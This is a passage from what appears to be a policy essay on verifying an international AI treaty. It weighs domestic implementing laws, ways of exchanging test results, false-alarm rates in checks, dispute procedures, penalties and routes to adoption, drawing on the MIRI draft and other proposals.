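A treaty binds states, so each member would need a domestic law that binds its developers. The United States passed such a law for the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1998 and amended its Clean Air Act after ratifying the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer. For AI, the law would have to make developers run the agreed tests, report to a national authority, keep their records and allow the checking equipment on site. It would also have to penalize false reports. Like the MIRI draft, it should void any contract term that stops employees from reporting a breach.

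*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that a domestic regulator and a treaty body need different things from technical checks. A's regulator can demand documents, question managers and fine the company. B can do none of this, and it needs fingerprints that the developer made during training, because nobody can reliably recreate them afterwards. If A's law required only ordinary paperwork, its developer could obey the law and still leave A without the evidence it needs to prove its claims to B.

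Passing the law may be harder than signing the agreement. A formal treaty needs the support of two-thirds of voting US senators. A president can make some agreements without the Senate, but would usually need Congress to impose new duties on companies.

### Three ways to run the exchange

The two states could send their reports directly to each other, send them to an international secretariat, or rely on their own regulators and let an international body certify those regulators.

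| Arrangement | Secrecy | Speed | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct exchange | Few people see the reports, but they work for the rival | Hours or days | Each state relies on its own checks; other countries have to take its word |
| International secretariat | More people and computers could leak, but staff can keep details from members | Slower if members must agree on each step | Helps countries without their own experts; rivals may suspect the staff |
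| Certified regulators | No foreign official needs to handle the model | Fast within a country, slow between countries | Works among friendly states; a rival may suspect that a regulator is covering for its government |

Trager and colleagues designed the third arrangement, in which an International AI Organization would certify countries, not companies or models. They compare the organisation with the bodies that set standards for aviation, shipping and the fight against money laundering. National regulators would deal with the developers, which would reduce the risk that foreign inspectors learn how to build a frontier model and let the authorities respond quickly to violations. The organisation could also monitor companies for countries that lack the staff to do it themselves.

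B would learn from certification that A has suitable rules and enforces them, but not what M scored on the biological-weapons test, T. If A's regulator announced a pass, B would have only A's word for it. The organisation could partly fix this by certifying only regulators that run T in an agreed sealed machine and forward the signed verdict.

Direct exchange looks like the best way for the United States and China to share test results, because neither is likely to trust another body's judgment on its own security. A small secretariat could still keep the calendar, store fingerprints and run the neutral data centre. Certification would suit the many countries that have some AI industry but no frontier models. The MIRI draft also mixes arrangements, with a secretariat for everyone and independent verification by the United States and China.

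### Who may read the results, and for how long?

Intelligence agencies often share material on the condition that the recipient does not pass it on without the sender's permission. A treaty could adopt the same rule. All members might learn that A had reported on time, while only B and a few named specialists learned the verdict. The MIRI draft contains an exception that lets the head of the secretariat publish details if this may be necessary to reduce the risk of human extinction. That would give one official a great deal of power over A's secrets. But if publication always required A's consent, A could suppress a warning that other countries needed. A narrower exception could allow publication of a warning but not the evidence behind it.

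The MIRI draft sets no period for keeping evidence. B would want the evidence kept for later re-examination, but A would fear its theft for as long as it existed. B could keep the fingerprints of M's training snapshots indefinitely, and A could hold the snapshots under joint seal until a fixed number of years after it retired M. If A destroyed the snapshots early, the treaty could treat this as a refusal to cooperate.

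### Changing the tests without reopening the treaty

A test can become useless within months, while treaty amendments typically take years. The duty should therefore be in the treaty's articles, and the tests, limits and thresholds in an annex that is easier to change. Under the MIRI draft, the head of the secretariat can make urgent changes to thresholds at once, but each change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it. The council would initially consist of the United States and China, and either could block a change. A full review would take place every three years.

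A could use its veto to block a new version of T that M's successor was about to fail, and keep reporting passes on the old version. To discourage this, the treaty could give every test an expiry date. After that date, A could no longer cite a pass on the old version, so both states would have a reason to agree on a replacement.

### The arithmetic of false alarms

Suppose A and B each declare ten models a year, with ten checked claims per model. That makes 200 checks. If a check has a 1% chance of wrongly marking a true claim as false, and errors are independent, the chance of at least one false accusation in a year is

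1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 87%.

On average there would be two. More accurate checks help, but the error rate has to be very low before false alarms become rare:

| Error rate per check | Expected false alarms a year | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2 | 87% |
| 0.1% | 0.2 | 18% |
| 0.01% | 0.02 | 2% |

Most alarms could be false even if some states cheat. If two of the 200 claims are lies and the checks catch 80% of lies, B can expect 1.6 correct alarms and about two false ones. Repeating each failed check would remove nearly all the false alarms, provided the two checks' errors were independent. But if B dropped every case that passed the second check, it would catch only 64% of the lies.

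Repeated checks often share the same error. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. During the 1980s, Washington repeatedly accused Moscow of likely violations, based on earthquake sensors. Many seismologists replied that the rock under the Soviet test site carried the waves better than the rock in Nevada, which made the explosions look larger than they were. More readings with the same formula would have repeated the mistake. In 1988 each country measured an explosion at the other's test site, and they later agreed on better methods. A second check of M should therefore use different hardware or a different program where possible.

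### A private stage before any charge

Because false alarms are almost certain, B should have to raise a failed check privately before it accuses A in public. The MIRI draft requires the other state to acknowledge a concern within 36 hours and explain within five days, half the longest time that the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. For M, the procedure might run as follows:

1. B tells A which check failed, and A immediately seals the records involved.
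2. A acknowledges the message within 36 hours and offers an explanation within five days, such as a faulty chip or an outdated marking key.
3. The neutral data centre repeats the check while engineers from both states watch. Until it finishes, A may keep using M internally but may not release it.
4. If the result is still in doubt, a joint panel examines the evidence and can ask for interviews or an inspection.
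5. After a fixed period, perhaps 30 days, B may take the case to other members or make it public.

The site needs enough computing equipment to meet the deadlines. One of M's 13-minute training stretches used about 900 chip-days of computation, so a rack of 72 similar chips would take 12.5 days to repeat it. To finish within five days, the site would need at least 180 chips.

A could use the private stage to stall, so that stage needs a time limit. B could also raise doubts repeatedly to learn more about M. An annual cap on B's challenges would discourage this, similar to the MIRI draft's limit of 20 short-notice inspections per country a year.

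### What follows a breach or a refusal?

The response should depend on the offence. A late report might lead only to an earlier date for the next one, while a false test result could mean that A had to withdraw M and accept more frequent checks. Refusal is harder to classify, because A may be hiding either a violation or an unrelated secret. The treaty could let A offer another way to prove the claim, with the claim treated as false if A offered none.

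The MIRI draft lists much heavier penalties. Its council could order extra monitoring, require a state to give up AI hardware or call for sanctions. As a last resort, members could sabotage or bomb data centres to stop the development of superintelligence. Such an attack would be far out of proportion to a missing test report, and between nuclear powers it could be more dangerous than the breach.

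The draft could also be hard to enforce against the United States and China, where enforcement matters most. The Executive Council decides by consensus, so either country could block a finding against itself or an inspection of its own sites. Scher suggests that an international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, could approve searches instead. Scher also notes that the draft leaves open how countries should punish individuals who break the research ban.

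Under Trager and colleagues' proposal, certified countries would ban imports of goods made with AI from uncertified ones, and might stop exporting AI chips to them. To keep its own certificate, each country would have to write these penalties into law. International sanctions often fail because governments must agree to impose them, but these penalties would start automatically and continue until governments agreed to stop them. The penalties would put strong pressure on a small country, but less on the United States or China, whose products many other countries would struggle to replace.

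A and B would mainly have to rely on reciprocity to enforce the duty. If A stopped reporting, B could withhold its own results and any benefits it had granted under the treaty. Baker and colleagues suggest that one such benefit could be access to AI chips, because a state that could verify how foreign buyers use its chips might not need to ban exports to whole countries. If the United States gave China access to American chips on these terms, China would lose it by breaking the agreement.

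Either state could also leave the treaty. The MIRI draft requires 12 months' notice and the removal or destruction of the departing state's large groups of chips. A major power would be unlikely to honour these terms. A reporting duty could require only a final declaration and a promise to keep protecting the other state's secrets.

### Routes to adoption

Allied governments could begin with a pilot, because their institutes already test models together and would lose less if something leaked. The pilot would show whether the machines work, how often honest claims fail a check and how long it takes to settle a dispute. But allies have little reason to cheat, so to learn whether the system could withstand a rival, they would have to assign one team to play a dishonest state A, with permission to tamper with the equipment.

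A narrow exchange between the United States and China would involve the right countries from the start. The MIRI draft outlines one possible path, as a hypothetical scenario rather than a recommendation. After a joint declaration, the two would open secure lines between their AI officials and notify each other of very large training runs and deployments. Once a year, they would confidentially describe the purpose, abilities and hardware of their most consequential systems, without sharing weights or algorithms. They would negotiate limits and test ways to verify them only after these steps. Because the early disclosures would be unverified, the two states could add a sealed test of one older commercial model from each country. They could build on their existing plan for an incident channel, though neither government has offered to share test scores.

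A multilateral treaty would reach developers that rent chips abroad, but it would take the longest. Negotiators worked on the Chemical Weapons Convention for more than a decade. An AI treaty would also have to deal with Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips and which China claims as its territory. The MIRI draft cites nuclear inspections as a precedent. Taiwan is outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty but admits IAEA inspectors under an agreement that includes the United States.

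Trager and colleagues would start with a small group and expand it. In 2023 they proposed that governments use a global summit to set milestones and then agree on the organisation's structure within six months. Governments have not created the organisation. Allied pilots could test the equipment while a narrow US-China exchange tests whether rivals are willing to use it. Baker and colleagues note that shocks such as the Cuban missile crisis have produced quick cooperation between rivals, but after a similar shock in AI, governments could adopt only tools that already worked.

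### Objections and replies

Many governments would object on grounds of sovereignty to letting a rival check their most valuable technology. Supporters can reply that states have accepted foreign inspectors in chemical plants and missile bases in return for the right to inspect other states' sites, and that A could leave the treaty. This reply is stronger for a reporting duty than for the MIRI draft, which would let the United States and China stop each other's training runs.

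The burden would also be unequal. A country with many large developers would reveal more than one with few, and countries with no frontier models would have little say if the two powers ran the system. High thresholds would spare most countries from reporting, and under the MIRI draft the council's members would pay the regular budget. Trager and colleagues would give seats on their proposed organisation's board to countries without frontier AI. These measures would not remove the imbalance between A and B if one is ahead, so the leader would probably want something in return.

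Critics also fear that governments would abuse the monitoring to spy on rivals or control their own citizens. MIRI concedes that parts of its plan could serve an authoritarian government, but argues that an unregulated race to superintelligence would concentrate power even more. That argument will persuade only readers who think superintelligence is likely soon. Baker and colleagues offer safeguards that do not depend on that forecast. They would monitor only very large uses of AI chips and require several parties to approve any enforcement through the monitoring equipment. A reporting duty can be safer still if the equipment cannot switch chips off.

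Finally, governments might promise checks that the technology cannot yet perform, then become less careful because they had signed a treaty. The MIRI draft would use resident inspectors until better devices exist, and would require owners to switch off chips that nobody could check. Few states would accept that for their main data centres. But the draft also warns against waiting, because chips will spread and models may become dangerous to run as well as to train. The 1963 test ban offers a compromise, since it left out the underground explosions that needed inspections. An AI treaty could similarly require proof only for claims that existing tools can check, and label the rest as unverified. A claim could move into the first group once the equipment for checking it had withstood attacks by both states' engineers.
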